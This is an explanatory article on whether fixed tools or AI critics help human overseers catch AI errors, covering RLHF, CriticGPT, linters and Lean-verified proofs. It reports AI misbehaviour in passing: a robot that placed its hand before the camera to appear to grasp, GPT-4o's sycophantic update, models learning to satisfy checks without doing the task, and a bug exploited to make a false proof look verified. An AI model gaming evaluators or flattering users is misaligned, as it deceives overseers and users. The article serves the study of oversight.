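# Fixed Tools or AI Critics: What Helps Human Overseers Catch the Errors of AI Models

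## The task of the human overseer and the two kinds of help

A human overseer decides whether something an AI model has produced, such as an answer, a piece of code or a summary, is correct or acceptable. Overseers can use two kinds of help. An instrument is a program that applies a fixed rule, open to inspection, and always gives the same verdict on the same input. Examples include programs that run tests on new code or check whether a cited article exists. An AI critic is a language model that reads the output and reports problems, either in free text or as a bare verdict such as "incorrect". People who build and study oversight disagree about which kind of help catches more errors and how each affects the overseer.

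*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight broadly as deliberate human activity, possibly with technological support, that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. This includes taking control when a system fails. The paper treats error detection as a separate goal, whose success depends on how detectable the errors are, how capable the overseer is and how well the available interventions work. Instruments and critics mostly affect detectability. *Co-audit* (Gordon, Negreanu and colleagues, 2023), a Microsoft Research paper, coined its title term for any checking that a person does with tools, and added that the tool "may or may not itself use AI technology". Much of the later disagreement is about whether it matters if the tool uses AI.

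People check model output in many settings. Some rate answers for use in training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 models reports that the company engages workers for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing. Programmers review code, including the security patches that Anthropic's scanning product suggests for human review. Others verify facts, as in *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), where a rater takes one sentence from a model's answer, searches the web and marks the sentence accurate or not.

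The overseer's task is hard, and longer outputs make it harder. Gordon and colleagues point out that someone checking a colleague's summary can reason about what the colleague meant and where people usually make mistakes, whereas a model's invented detail has no motive behind it. With agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps, the finished output may not show what went wrong along the way, so *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues for supervision during the work. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires high-risk systems to let overseers detect anomalies, override outputs and stay aware of their own tendency to rely too much on the machine.

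### Why missed errors matter in training

An overseer who misses a mistake in a finished report lets one mistake through, but missing one while rating outputs during training may contribute to many more, because training uses the ratings to shape the model's behaviour.

The method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an early version with simulated robots. A person watched two short clips of a robot and picked the one that came closer to a backflip. A program inferred a reward function, the scoring rule that best explained these choices, and the robot practised to score highly under it. About 900 choices were enough to teach it the backflip. For language models, Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes three steps. First, developers train a model that can follow users' questions.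 Next, they collect human preferences between answers and use them to train a reward model, a second model that predicts what people prefer. Finally, they adjust the first model so that its answers score highly with the second.

Reward models commonly use the Bradley–Terry formula, which gives every answer a score r and sets the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B at

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

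The scores are fitted to raters' choices, whether or not the raters are right. Suppose raters compare a fluent wrong answer with a clumsy right one and pick the wrong one seven times in ten. The fitted scores then put the wrong answer ahead by about 0.85, the natural logarithm of 7/3, and training pushes the model towards fluent wrong answers. Adding more raters of the same kind would not help, because their mistakes lean in the same direction and averaging does not cancel them.

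The 2017 project encountered this problem almost immediately. A robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead placed its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. OpenAI added thick white lines to the picture to help the human evaluators judge depth.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a related failure in a released product. In April 2025, an update made GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, flatter users and validate their doubts and anger. OpenAI began to withdraw the update after three days. Among other changes, the company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to the reward, and it believes that the changes together weakened the signal that had held sycophancy in check. OpenAI reconstructed this explanation afterwards and did not isolate how much the clicks contributed, but it does say that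 user feedback can favour more agreeable responses, as one would expect.

Developers now train models with verifiable rewards, where a program scores the output, as well as with human ratings. In *What Broke & Why*, a handbook on this kind of training, Verma (2026) contrasts preference tuning, which trains against a learned judge, with training against a program such as a unit test or an exact-match check. So the choice between a fixed rule and a judging model arises during training as well as after it. People still have to choose the rules and decide whether the results are good. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) write in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* that oversight today "bottoms out in human judgement".

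### From linter to critique

Some kinds of help fall between a plain instrument and a free-form critic, and for each it is useful to ask who or what makes the judgement. A few terms from software help here. Static analysis checks code for suspect patterns without running it, and a linter is the simplest tool of this kind. A test runs the code on a chosen input and compares the result with an expected one. A test oracle is whatever determines the correct result.

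| Help | What the overseer receives | Who or what makes the judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Linter | A list of lines that match a suspect pattern | The people who wrote the rule, in advance; a program applies it |
| Human-written test | Pass or fail | The person who wrote down the expected result; a machine compares |
| AI-written test, run by a machine | Pass or fail, and a test to read | A model decides what the right result is; a machine compares |
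| AI-selected quotations | Passages from sources, with no verdict | A model decides which passages matter; the overseer decides whether the output is true |
| AI verdict | "Correct" or "incorrect", perhaps with a confidence score | A model; the overseer decides whether to accept its verdict |
| AI critique | A written list of alleged problems | A model decides what to complain about; the overseer decides whether each complaint holds |

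For example, a shop offers free delivery on orders of 50 euros or more, but a model writes code that makes delivery free only above 50, so a customer who spends exactly 50 pays for it. The linter reports no error because the code is well formed. A human-written test catches the error if its author tried an order of exactly 50, but not if the author tried only 20 and 80. An AI-written test could also catch it, but if the model that wrote the test misread the policy the same way, the test contains the wrong expected result and the faulty code passes every time. A quotation from the shop's policy shows the overseer the words "or more", but the overseer still has to spot the mismatch. A verdict of "incorrect" would be right but would leave the overseer to find out why. A critique might identify the faulty line, but it might also wrongly flag three others.

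AI-written tests are hard to classify. Once written, a test is an instrument that anybody can read and that gives the same result on every run, but its oracle came from a model. Quotations are hard to classify in the opposite way, since the model only selects the passages and the overseer can check each one against its source. When overseers see sources and quotations without the AI's reasoning or verdict, they have evidence-only assistance, one of the forms that Jain and colleagues compare in their fact-checking experiments. The best-known early critic in the full sense is CriticGPT, which OpenAI trained to write critiques of code.

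### Counting what a check catches

Suppose 20 of 100 outputs are wrong. The base rate, which is the share of outputs that are wrong before anyone applies a check, is then 20%. Suppose also that a check flags 23 of the 100 outputs, of which 15 are wrong and eight are correct.

- Recall is the share of real errors that the check finds: 15 of 20, or 75%.
- Precision is the share of warnings that point to real errors: 15 of 23, or about 65%.
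- The false alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that the check wrongly flags: 8 of 80, or 10%.

Precision depends heavily on the base rate of errors, so a check can become less useful as models improve, even if the check itself doesn't change. If the same check is used on better outputs, with only 4 wrong in 100, it finds 3 of the 4 but also flags about 10 of the 96 correct ones. Fewer than one warning in four is real, and an overseer who has learned this from experience may stop reading the warnings.

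Accuracy alone hides most of this. A check that never flags anything is right on 80 of the first 100 outputs and 96 of the second 100, but it finds no errors. Psychologists use signal detection theory to study judgements made from uncertain evidence. The theory separates the ability to tell two kinds of case apart from the readiness to raise an alarm, which simple accuracy measures confuse, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science (OECS). Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply the theory to human overseers, who can also be good at spotting errors or merely quick to object.

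A check's own scores do not show whether it helps, because a person has to act on it. Over-reliance means following an aid when it is wrong, and so doing worse than without it. Under-reliance means failing to use an aid when it is right. Suppose an overseer working alone would catch 7 of the 15 errors that the check flags and 3 of the 5 that it misses, for a total of 10. With the check, the overseer assumes that anything unflagged is safe and passes all 5 missed errors. Three of those are cases of over-reliance, since the overseer would have caught them alone. The overseer also dismisses 4 correct warnings as noise, which is under-reliance, and acts on the other 11. The total rises from 10 to 11, but an overseer who acted on every correct warning and still caught those three errors would have reached 18.

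An improved average can therefore hide losses. *Scalable Oversight*, a talk by a Google DeepMind researcher, recommends splitting the results into cases where the assistant was right and cases where it was wrong, so that both failures are visible.

Researchers define over-reliance differently. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, count any acceptance of incorrect advice as over-reliance. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) adds that the person must have been right beforehand and then switched, which comes closer to measuring harm but requires a record of the person's first opinion. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) objects to judging reliance by the outcomes of single cases, because deferring to an adviser that one can expect to do better than oneself is a sound strategy even when the adviser is wrong. That seems a fair way to judge the person, but a count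 of the errors that get through still has to be based on outcomes.

### Three meanings of "reliable"

Arguments about fixed tools and AI critics often depend on what "reliable" means. It can mean that a check gives the same result every time it is run on the same input (repeatability), that it is right when it flags an error (precision), or that it catches most errors (recall). A repeatable check can still have low precision and low recall.

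An instrument is repeatable by construction, because a fixed rule gives the same result every time it runs on the same input. (A test that depends on today's date or on a network connection does not really get the same input twice.) Precision is often good when the rule is narrow, though a crude rule can produce many false alarms. Good recall is not guaranteed, because a rule can catch only the kinds of errors its writers foresaw. The linter in the delivery example will pass the faulty line every time, so running it again gains nothing.

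*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) requires a valid judge to keep its verdict when an edit changes nothing relevant, and to change its verdict when a small edit changes something relevant. The linter fails the second requirement, because its verdict stays the same when the delivery code is corrected from "more than 50" to "50 or more".

AI critics tend to be less repeatable than fixed tools, since language models usually choose their words with some randomness. Turning the randomness down does not always remove it. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), only one of the eleven AI essay graders became fully deterministic at the lowest setting. Many critics do give nearly the same answer each time, but this is weak evidence that they are right. Some judges in *Reliability without Validity* (2026) give almost perfectly consistent verdicts from run to run, yet often reverse them when the two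 answers they compare swap places. Critics may still cover a wider range of problems than fixed tools, because a model can raise a problem for which nobody has written a rule.

### Where the positions part

Defenders of fixed tools value them because anyone can inspect and rerun their checks. Defenders of AI critics reply that no rule covers most of the errors that a long answer can contain. Others want AI models to produce evidence, such as tests or quotations, that a machine or a person can then check. The three groups disagree on four questions.

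The two kinds of help may find different errors. A plausible-but-wrong patch is a code change that passes the available tests but is still incorrect, so those tests cannot catch it. Whether critics catch such patches, and how many false alarms they raise in doing so, is an empirical question.

Either kind of help could mislead the overseer, who might reject a correct answer because of a persuasive critique or accept a wrong one because of a green tick.

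Fixed checks can do less outside software, because code is unusual in that a machine can run it. A program can confirm that a cited paper exists or that a reported percentage is arithmetically possible, but much of medicine, law and ordinary prose has no equivalent of a test suite.

Training a model against a check can teach it to satisfy the check without doing the task. When the author and critic are similar models, their errors may be correlated, meaning that they tend to fail on the same cases. The critic's approval then adds little in the cases where the overseer most needs a second opinion.

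## The case for fixed instruments

Asking a language model to check its own work can fail. Gordon and colleagues describe a lawyer who used ChatGPT to write a court filing that cited invented cases. When he asked whether the cases were real, ChatGPT answered that they were, and a judge later fined him. A search of a legal database would have shown that the cases did not exist. The first of the paper's ten design principles is therefore not to rely on the model alone to audit itself. The ninth is to reuse tools built for checking human work, such as debuggers for spreadsheet formulas, since a formula can contain the same errors whether a person or a model wrote it. Co-audit, the paper's subject, also includes AI-based tools, so the paper only partly supports the case for fixed ones.

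Supporters of fixed tools argue that checking a rule is more worthwhile than checking an AI critic. Someone can read the rule, test it on examples and correct it, and their findings remain valid as long as the rule doesn't change. One expert can do this for everyone who uses the tool. With an AI critic, the overseer has to judge each new complaint separately, because earlier complaints being correct doesn't guarantee that the next one will be.

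A program also doesn't become less reliable with repeated use, and its warnings aren't tailored to persuade. A linter's false warnings have the same dull wording as its correct ones, whereas a language model can write a persuasive paragraph about a problem that does not exist.

Most fixed checks take very little computation to repeat. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* gives the example of Amazon's cloud storage, whose security controls use SMT solvers, programs that automatically solve problems written in a simple logical language. These solvers are predictable enough to run a billion times a day.

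The last argument for fixed tools is that they leave the judgement to the person. The tool reports a fact, such as an unused variable on line 12, and the overseer decides whether it matters. In practice, though, people may treat a green tick as the decision. Gordon and colleagues expected users to over-rely on a tool when they misunderstand what it covers and how accurate it is, and recommended that tools state which types of error they can handle. They also worried that people might come to produce only the kinds of work the tools can verify.

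### One function, four tools

Suppose a shop owner asks an AI model for a function that returns the typical value of an order. The owner has the median in mind, which is the middle value when the orders are sorted, because a few very large orders would distort an average. The request doesn't mention this. The model writes the following Python code:

```python
def typical_order(amounts: list[float]) -> float:
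    count = len(amounts)
    return sum(amounts) / len(amounts)
```

The function adds up the amounts and divides by how many there are, which gives the mean. It crashes if there are no orders, and it computes `count` without ever using it. The model has also edited another file, so that free delivery now starts at 40 euros instead of 50, although nobody asked for that. Four common tools give these results:

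| Fault | Linter | Type checker | Unit tests | Diff tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unused variable | Reports it | Silent | Silent | Shows the line, without comment |
| Crash on an empty list | Silent | Silent | Fail if a test uses an empty list | Shows the line, without comment |
| Changed delivery limit | Silent | Silent | Fail if a test uses an order of, say, 45 euros | Shows the old and new lines |
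| Mean instead of median | Silent | Silent | Fail if the tests' author knew that the owner wanted the median | Shows the line, without comment |

A linter first parses the code, turning the text into a syntax tree. The tree for this function has one branch for each of the two statements. The second branch contains a division, with a call to `sum` on the left and a call to `len` on the right. Each of the linter's rules describes a pattern to look for in the tree. The rule for unused variables collects the names that the function assigns and the names that it reads, then reports any that appear only in the first group. Here that is `count`.

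The linter never runs the code, so it doesn't trigger the crash. A rule against dividing by the length of a list would flag this function, but it would also flag every other average in the program, including those where an earlier line rules out an empty list.

A type checker works with kinds of value, such as whole numbers, decimal numbers and text. The first line of the function declares that it takes a list of decimal numbers and returns one decimal number. The checker compares the body with this declaration. The sum of the list is a number, its length is a whole number, and dividing one by the other gives a decimal number, so the body passes. The checker also examines every place where the program uses the function and reports an error if, for instance, a line passes it text. It accepts an empty list of decimal numbers because that has the same type as a full one. It also cannot distinguish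 the mean from the median, because both are decimal numbers.

A unit test checks one small piece of code, such as this function. A first test might use orders of 10, 20 and 30 euros, with 20 as the expected result. The function passes, but it would also pass if it computed the median, because the mean and median are both 20. A second test uses an empty list. The function tries to divide zero by zero, Python stops with an error, and the test fails. The test's author had to decide what the function should return when there are no orders, perhaps zero or a "no data" marker. A third test could use orders of 10, 20 and 90 euros, for which the mean is 40 and the median 20. Setting the expected result to 20 would expose the misunderstanding, but only someone who already knew the owner wanted the median would do that.

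A diff tool compares the old and new versions of each file. It typically finds the longest series of lines that both versions contain in the same order, then marks the remaining old lines as removed and the remaining new lines as added. In the delivery file, it shows that a line with 40 has replaced a line with 50. The tool doesn't mark the change as an error, but the owner will recognise that nobody requested it. This works well when only a few lines have changed, but if the model had changed 2,000, the owner would still have to read a lot of code.

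### How a rule earns trust

An ordinary linter also doesn't flag the function's use of `float`, a format that stores most decimal fractions only approximately. An amount such as 0.10 euros is slightly off, and the errors can add up in a set of accounts. In *Specification Before Generation*, Dhuri (2026) built checkers for this and eight other kinds of defect, including timestamps without a time zone, passwords stored in a weak form and payment code that may charge a customer twice if a request is repeated. The checkers mostly search the syntax tree, as a linter does. Dhuri used them to score 500 Python programs that five AI models wrote for 50 tasks like those in finance, healthcare and insurance.

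Before scoring anything, Dhuri tested each checker on eleven samples that contained its defect and eleven that did not. The checker had to flag all of the first group and none of the second. During development, Dhuri also found and fixed faults in two checkers. The checker for comparisons between money amounts missed some evidence that a value was a `float`, and the checker for unsafe database queries missed a case. Dhuri kept these cases as permanent tests to catch the faults if they return.

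Tests of this kind show that a rule does what its author intended. They are much weaker evidence of recall on real code, because the same person wrote the rules and chose the samples, and any form of the defect that person didn't think of would be missing from both.

Dhuri traded recall for precision. Each checker was meant to flag only patterns "defensible line by line to a hostile reviewer". This suits overseers, who tend to stop reading warnings that are often wrong. After the scoring, Dhuri examined a random sample of 18 findings and judged them all to be real defects. The result is encouraging, but the sample is small and Dhuri built the tools. Even if one finding in seven were false, a sample of 18 would contain no false ones about 6% of the time. Dhuri does not claim a precision figure.

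With this design, a clean result means little. Code can pass all nine checkers and still be wrong, as Dhuri points out, and the study did not test whether the programs did their jobs. A clean result can even mean that a check never ran. Sixteen of the 500 files had been cut off partway through, and most of the checkers could not parse them. These checkers returned no findings instead of reporting a failure, so nearly all the broken files counted as clean. Dhuri found the problem about two weeks later while auditing the published archive. Excluding these files did not change the study's conclusions, but an overseer relying on the same checkers in daily work would have seen a clean result for an incomplete program. A checker should report "could not check" separately from "found nothing".

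Fixed rules also make scoring repeatable. Dhuri published the programs, the checkers and the scoring code, so anyone can run the scoring again and get the same counts. Asking the five models for the programs again would not produce exactly the same text.

### Proofs too long to read

The most powerful checks of this kind come from mathematics. Lean is a proof assistant, a language for writing mathematics so precisely that a computer can check every step. It works like the type checker above, but its types can express far more. For example, a Lean type can require a list to be non-empty, so a program that might pass an empty list to the average function fails the check before it runs. A type can also express a whole theorem. A proof of the theorem is then code that has this type, and Lean's kernel, a small program at its core, checks that it does.

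The kernel examines only the finished proof, so it doesn't matter whether a professor or a thousand AI agents wrote it. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes a case from August 2026. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles presented a proof in 1993, but two months into the checking, a reviewer's question exposed a serious gap that took him a year to repair. The published proof was 129 pages long. Dozens of agents running Anthropic's Claude model took 11 days to write a version in Lean, which is 13 million lines long, more than any person is going to read.

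Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* explains how the team checked the result. People wrote the one-line statement of the theorem and no other mathematics. The agents broke the work into 29,511 theorems on a shared platform, which checked each proof separately, assuming that the theorems it relied on were true. Because separate checks do not guarantee that the pieces fit together, the team rebuilt everything outside the platform, first theorem by theorem and then as a single project. That build fails if the final theorem depends on anything beyond Lean's three standard axioms, or if any proof contains "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing argument.

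The team then ran two tools from other developers. One confirmed that the theorem matched a statement in a separate reference file and rechecked the whole proof with the kernel. The other, a second kernel written independently in a different programming language, also accepted the proof. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who leads a separate effort to put the theorem into Lean, reports in Xena's *FLT* (2026) that he compiled the code and repeated the statement comparison himself. A full build takes nearly six hours on a machine with 96 processor cores, according to figures Claude compiled for Anthropic. That is a lot of computation for an automatic check, but far less work than reading 13 million lines.

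During the run the agents also reviewed one another's statements, much as AI critics would. On the last day one of them reported that it had approved a false lemma, or auxiliary theorem. It had relied on an argument for one case, and when another agent worked that case out in full, it found a counterexample. The episode illustrates the case for fixed checks. The reviews saved effort by catching false statements early, but a reviewer's mistake could only waste time, because the kernel would not have accepted a proof of the false lemma.

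Buzzard thinks the Fermat project reveals essentially nothing new about the theorem itself, since he was already 99.9% sure the proof was sound. A larger project turned up errors. Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The original proof covers about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. The company's staff directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days and produced 43.1 million lines of Lean.

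The translation exposed many problems in the published arguments. Most were minor, such as misprints, wrong table entries and missing conditions, but 34 were noteworthy enough to need resolving. The most substantial concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, uses a different route to that theorem from the published one. The kernel rejects a step that lacks a necessary condition, whereas an expert reading the proof may supply the condition without noticing that it is missing.

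AI models are also producing such proofs faster. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that its newer models formalized the Fermat proof in 30 hours, and *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a team of 1,000 agents that reproduced the result. In its September announcement, Anthropic argued that formal proofs should not replace explanations that people can follow, but may be the only feasible way for mathematicians to keep up with AI's output.

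The checker needs checking too. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows how the security company used a bug outside Lean's kernel to make a nonsensical proof of the theorem appear verified. The proof's list of axioms revealed the problem because it included an extra axiom that assumes Lean's compiler is correct. Anthropic's build, which allows only the three standard axioms, would have rejected the proof. Lean's developers fixed the bug within five days.

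### Who writes the specification?

The kernel certifies that a proof establishes its statement, but a person still has to check that the statement means what everyone thinks it means. This is easy for Fermat's Last Theorem. Asher (2026), in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, reproduces the final statement, which takes up a few lines. The statement is that if n is at least 3 and a, b and c are positive, then aⁿ + bⁿ does not equal cⁿ.

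Even a statement this short could be too strong or too weak. If its author forgot to require positive numbers, it would be too strong and therefore false, since 0ⁿ + 1ⁿ = 1ⁿ. Nobody could prove it, and the failure would probably lead someone to recheck the statement. But if the author accidentally required n to be both at least 3 and less than 3, the statement would be too weak. No number would qualify, so the theorem would be true only because it covered no cases. The kernel would accept a very short proof, and the mistake could go unnoticed.

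The classification of finite simple groups is much harder to state. Besides several infinite families, it includes 26 exceptional groups, each of which needs a definition. *Formal Abstract of the CFSG* (van Doorn, 2019) described a project, begun before any such proof existed, to write just the statement in Lean, using an axiom that let the project leave out proofs. The theorem is that every finite simple group is on the list. If a definition wrongly excluded a real group, the theorem would be false and the proof would fail. If a definition were so loose that every group satisfied it, the theorem would be easy to prove but worthless, and only someone who read the definitions carefully would notice.

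Someone who sees the name of a famous theorem in the Fermat proof's code could also wrongly assume that Lean has verified the theorem's general form. Asher compared parts of the proof with the papers it draws on, using one AI agent to report differences and a second to challenge the report. The comparison established no mathematical error, but it found that some intermediate results cover only special cases or use different definitions. The project's documentation warns that none of its versions of the famous theorems "should be cited as a formalisation of the general classical theorem". The final result is unaffected, because each intermediate theorem is strong enough for its use in the proof.

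Critics of fixed instruments see this as a general problem, because an instrument compares the work with a specification of what it should do, and somebody has to write that specification. The shop owner never wrote down "median", so the function could pass every check. Writing a complete specification may take as much thought as doing the task, and people often discover what they want only when they see a result. Gordon and colleagues allow for this when they say that someone who audits a model's response may conclude that the response is fine, that it contains a mistake, or that the original request was mistaken.

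One reply is that much of a specification is short, stable and reusable. Experienced engineers already know that money should not be a `float` and that a repeated request must not charge a customer twice, so they can write such rules down once. Dhuri's main experiment tested the effect of giving the rules to the AI model too. Each model attempted all 50 tasks twice, once with only the task and once with a fixed 267-word text of general requirements added. The checkers found 148 defects in the programs written without the text and 23 in those written with it. Dhuri wrote both the text and the checkers, but Bandit, a security scanner that other people developed, also found fewer problems in the programs written with the text (11, compared with 53).

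The experiment did not include a neutral text of the same length for comparison, so some of the gain may come from the models deliberating more over a longer prompt. Dhuri also does not claim that general requirements can replace task-specific ones. General requirements would have improved the shop's function by keeping euros out of `float`, but the function would still have computed the mean.

Another reply is that some instruments, such as the diff tool, work without a specification of the right answer. Gordon and colleagues describe another, a Microsoft spreadsheet tool called ColDeco, which helps people check columns that an AI model has calculated. It splits a calculation into intermediate columns that the user can inspect, and it groups rows by how the program behaves on them. In their example, a program was supposed to build initials from people's first, middle and last names. ColDeco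 showed one group of rows with initials and another where the result was missing. The tool had no rule about what initials should look like, but a user who saw the second group would know at once that something was wrong. Similarly, the shop owner might spot the mean by seeing a "typical order" of 40 euros beside orders of 10, 20 and 90.

A specification saves more reading the shorter it is relative to the work it covers. For Fermat's theorem, people have to read a few lines carefully, and the kernel can check 13 million. The three tests for the shop's function are about as long as the function, so at first they save the overseer almost no reading. They save more later, when an AI model rewrites the function and the same tests can be run again with no extra effort.

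## The case for AI critics

The shop owner's function could pass every check because the request never mentioned a median. A colleague reviewing the code might still have asked which kind of average "typical" meant. Supporters of AI critics want a model to review work in this way. They argue that many errors break no written rule. For example, a summary can miss the point of a story, and a program can do something sensible that nobody asked for.

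Supporters of AI critics also expect human reviewers to fall behind. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024), which introduced OpenAI's CriticGPT, argues that models will keep getting more intelligent and people will not. *Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026) says that senior engineers used to read code faster than junior ones could write it, but an agent now writes a thousand lines in less time than Osmani takes to read a paragraph. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey in which 45% of engineers and their managers called review capacity the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. The survey was sponsored by CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review.

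But the models that write the code are also improving, and their remaining mistakes may be harder to find. A critic therefore has to improve along with these models, as well as be better than human reviewers at finding errors.

Finally, a critic can explain what it found. Someone who reads "this line divides by zero if the list is empty" can confirm it in seconds, but might never have thought of empty lists without the critic. The benefit depends on checking a complaint being easier than finding the error. That is often true, but OpenAI later found exceptions.

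### Critiques of summaries

In an early test at OpenAI, reported in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained language models to criticise summaries that covered one aspect of a passage, such as a story's setting. In one example, a summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique pointed out that the kingdom was in a video game. A fixed tool would be unlikely to have a rule for catching that error.

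Paid workers then listed as many flaws in a summary as they could, either alone or with up to eight critiques from the model. Those with help listed about 50% more. They might have accepted some bad critiques too readily, so the researchers also used summaries in which other workers had deliberately planted a flaw. Workers with help found the planted flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for those without. Their longer lists were also almost as accurate. The people who wrote the misleading summaries judged 71% of the complaints valid when the workers had help and 73% when they did not.

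Larger models wrote summaries that were harder to fault, but their ability to criticise their own summaries improved even faster. This supports the hope that critics can keep up with the models they criticise. The trend was less clear on artificial tasks such as adding six-digit numbers, and Saunders and colleagues saw no strong reason to think it would always hold.

They also compared two ways of using a model to choose the better of two summaries. In one, the model only judged whether each summary had flaws. In the other, it wrote a critique of each, and a person decided how serious the criticism was. The model's judgements alone led to better choices, and larger models did not close the gap. The models apparently detected some problems that they did not describe in their critiques. This is a weakness because the main appeal of AI critics is that they explain what is wrong.

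The task was also fairly easy, taking workers at most about ten minutes. Nobody had an objective way to judge whether a summary was good.

### How OpenAI trained CriticGPT

CriticGPT is a model from the GPT-4 family that receives a question and an answer, usually containing code, and writes comments on quoted parts of the answer. OpenAI trained it with RLHF, as it did ChatGPT, except that people rated critiques instead of answers.

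Rating a critique is difficult if the rater doesn't know which bugs the code contains. The rater may be unable to tell whether a confident comment about an obscure library is right, and may not notice that the critique missed a serious problem. McAleese and colleagues therefore paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and to describe each bug as if they had caught it in a code review. To keep the bugs difficult, contractors tested each one on an existing critic and aimed for bugs that it missed in at least one of three attempts.

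The same contractor then compared four critiques of the altered code. Models had written three of them, and the fourth consisted of the contractor's own description of the bug. For each critique, the contractor rated on a scale from 1 to 7 whether it

- found the inserted bug,
- missed any other severe problem,
- contained nitpicks, and
- contained invented problems.

The contractor also gave each critique an overall rating. The researchers trained a reward model to predict the overall rankings, then used reinforcement learning to adjust CriticGPT so that its critiques scored highly.

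The known bug gave raters something definite to look for, and they agreed with one another more often than when they rated critiques of unaltered code. Critics trained without the tampered code did far worse in automated tests. But CriticGPT learned to leave out many kinds of error that contractors rarely inserted, so what it missed depended partly on which bugs the contractors thought of, just as fixed rules are limited by what their writers think of.

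### Trading missed bugs against invented ones

A critique that makes more claims is more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include a false one. McAleese and colleagues added a search procedure that lets developers choose the balance without retraining the critic:

1. The program forces the critic to start a comment by quoting part of the answer, and collects four different continuations.
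2. The reward model scores the four, and the program keeps the best two.
3. The program makes the critic add another quotation and comment to each of these, again in four ways, which gives eight longer critiques. It keeps the best two and repeats the step twice more.
4. From all 28 critiques (4 + 8 + 8 + 8), it picks the one with the highest value of

reward score + length modifier × number of highlights

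A highlight is a quoted passage with a comment. Suppose one critique has two highlights and a reward score of 1.0, while another has five highlights and a score of 0.4. A length modifier of 0.1 adds 0.1 per highlight, so the short critique totals 1.2 and the long one 0.9. With a modifier of 0.3, the short critique totals 1.6 and the long one 1.9. Raising the modifier therefore favors critiques with more highlights, which tends to increase recall and lower precision.

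The researchers tried settings that gave between two and five highlights on average, and used four as the standard. They did not know which balance would be best for training other models. Finding out would have meant collecting a separate set of ratings for every setting and training a model on each set.

### What CriticGPT caught

McAleese and colleagues compared CriticGPT with contractors from the pool that rated ChatGPT's answers. On code with natural bugs, raters preferred CriticGPT's critique to the human one in 63% of comparisons. On code with inserted bugs, they preferred CriticGPT's critique more than 80% of the time, and CriticGPT also caught substantially more of the bugs than the contractors did. The inserted bugs resembled CriticGPT's training data. A person had already caught the natural bugs, so those may have been unusually easy for people to find.

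The contractors could already run the code and look things up in manuals, and they spent a median of about 50 minutes on each example, while CriticGPT only read the text. The researchers attribute the contractors' poorer results mostly to shorter reviews, then to the difficulty of the bugs and gaps in their knowledge of particular libraries. Running code is of limited use to reviewers who don't think of the right input to try. However, the study did not compare CriticGPT with a prepared set of tests or the warnings of a static analyser, so it offers little evidence on how critics compare with well-designed tools. The researchers also thought that some people could surely outperform the models.

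CriticGPT also found problems outside code. The researchers ran it on ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called "flawless", most of which were not code. When it named a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer using the critique, and in 24% of cases agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without a critique, only 6% received similarly poor ratings.

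The two figures have different denominators. The 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT named a problem, while the 6% comes from a separate set without that filter. If CriticGPT had criticized half of the "flawless" answers, for example, those with confirmed problems would make up 12% of the total. Contractors did not confirm a substantial problem in the other 76% of the answers it criticized. CriticGPT could still help an overseer find errors in a large pile of approved work, but the overseer would have to do a lot of checking.

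In another experiment, contractors received CriticGPT's critique as a draft to edit. They often deleted comments but added their own less frequently, perhaps because the draft anchored their attention. These teams wrote more comprehensive critiques than people working alone and invented fewer problems than CriticGPT did alone. The teams did not catch more problems than CriticGPT alone, so the people mainly improved precision.

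McAleese and colleagues also report an experiment in which an early critic's comments made no significant difference. They gave contractors a right and a wrong solution to a hard programming-competition problem and 20 minutes to choose between them without running any code. The researchers suspect the comments didn't help because they had sampled ChatGPT many times to get a correct solution but asked for only one critique of each solution. They themselves knew which solution was right because they had checked both with a fixed tool, a test suite.

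The code in the main experiments was short, and CriticGPT could not look at other files. McAleese and colleagues did not examine bugs spread across many parts of a program. Even after training and search, the rate of invented bugs and nitpicks remained high. One published critique of an encryption program warns about both the name of a library and a skipped integrity check. They note that at least one of the critique's comments describes an invented bug, but the two warnings are worded with equal confidence, and a reader would need to know the library to tell a real bug from an invented one.

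### Could a fixed rule have caught it?

The paper's main illustration is a short security task. A user asks for a Python function that opens a file but refuses access to anything outside the folder `/safedir`. ChatGPT's solution works out the full path and then checks how it begins. Its core amounts to this:

```python
full_path = os.path.abspath(path)
if not full_path.startswith("/safedir"):
    raise FileAccessError("Access not allowed")
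```

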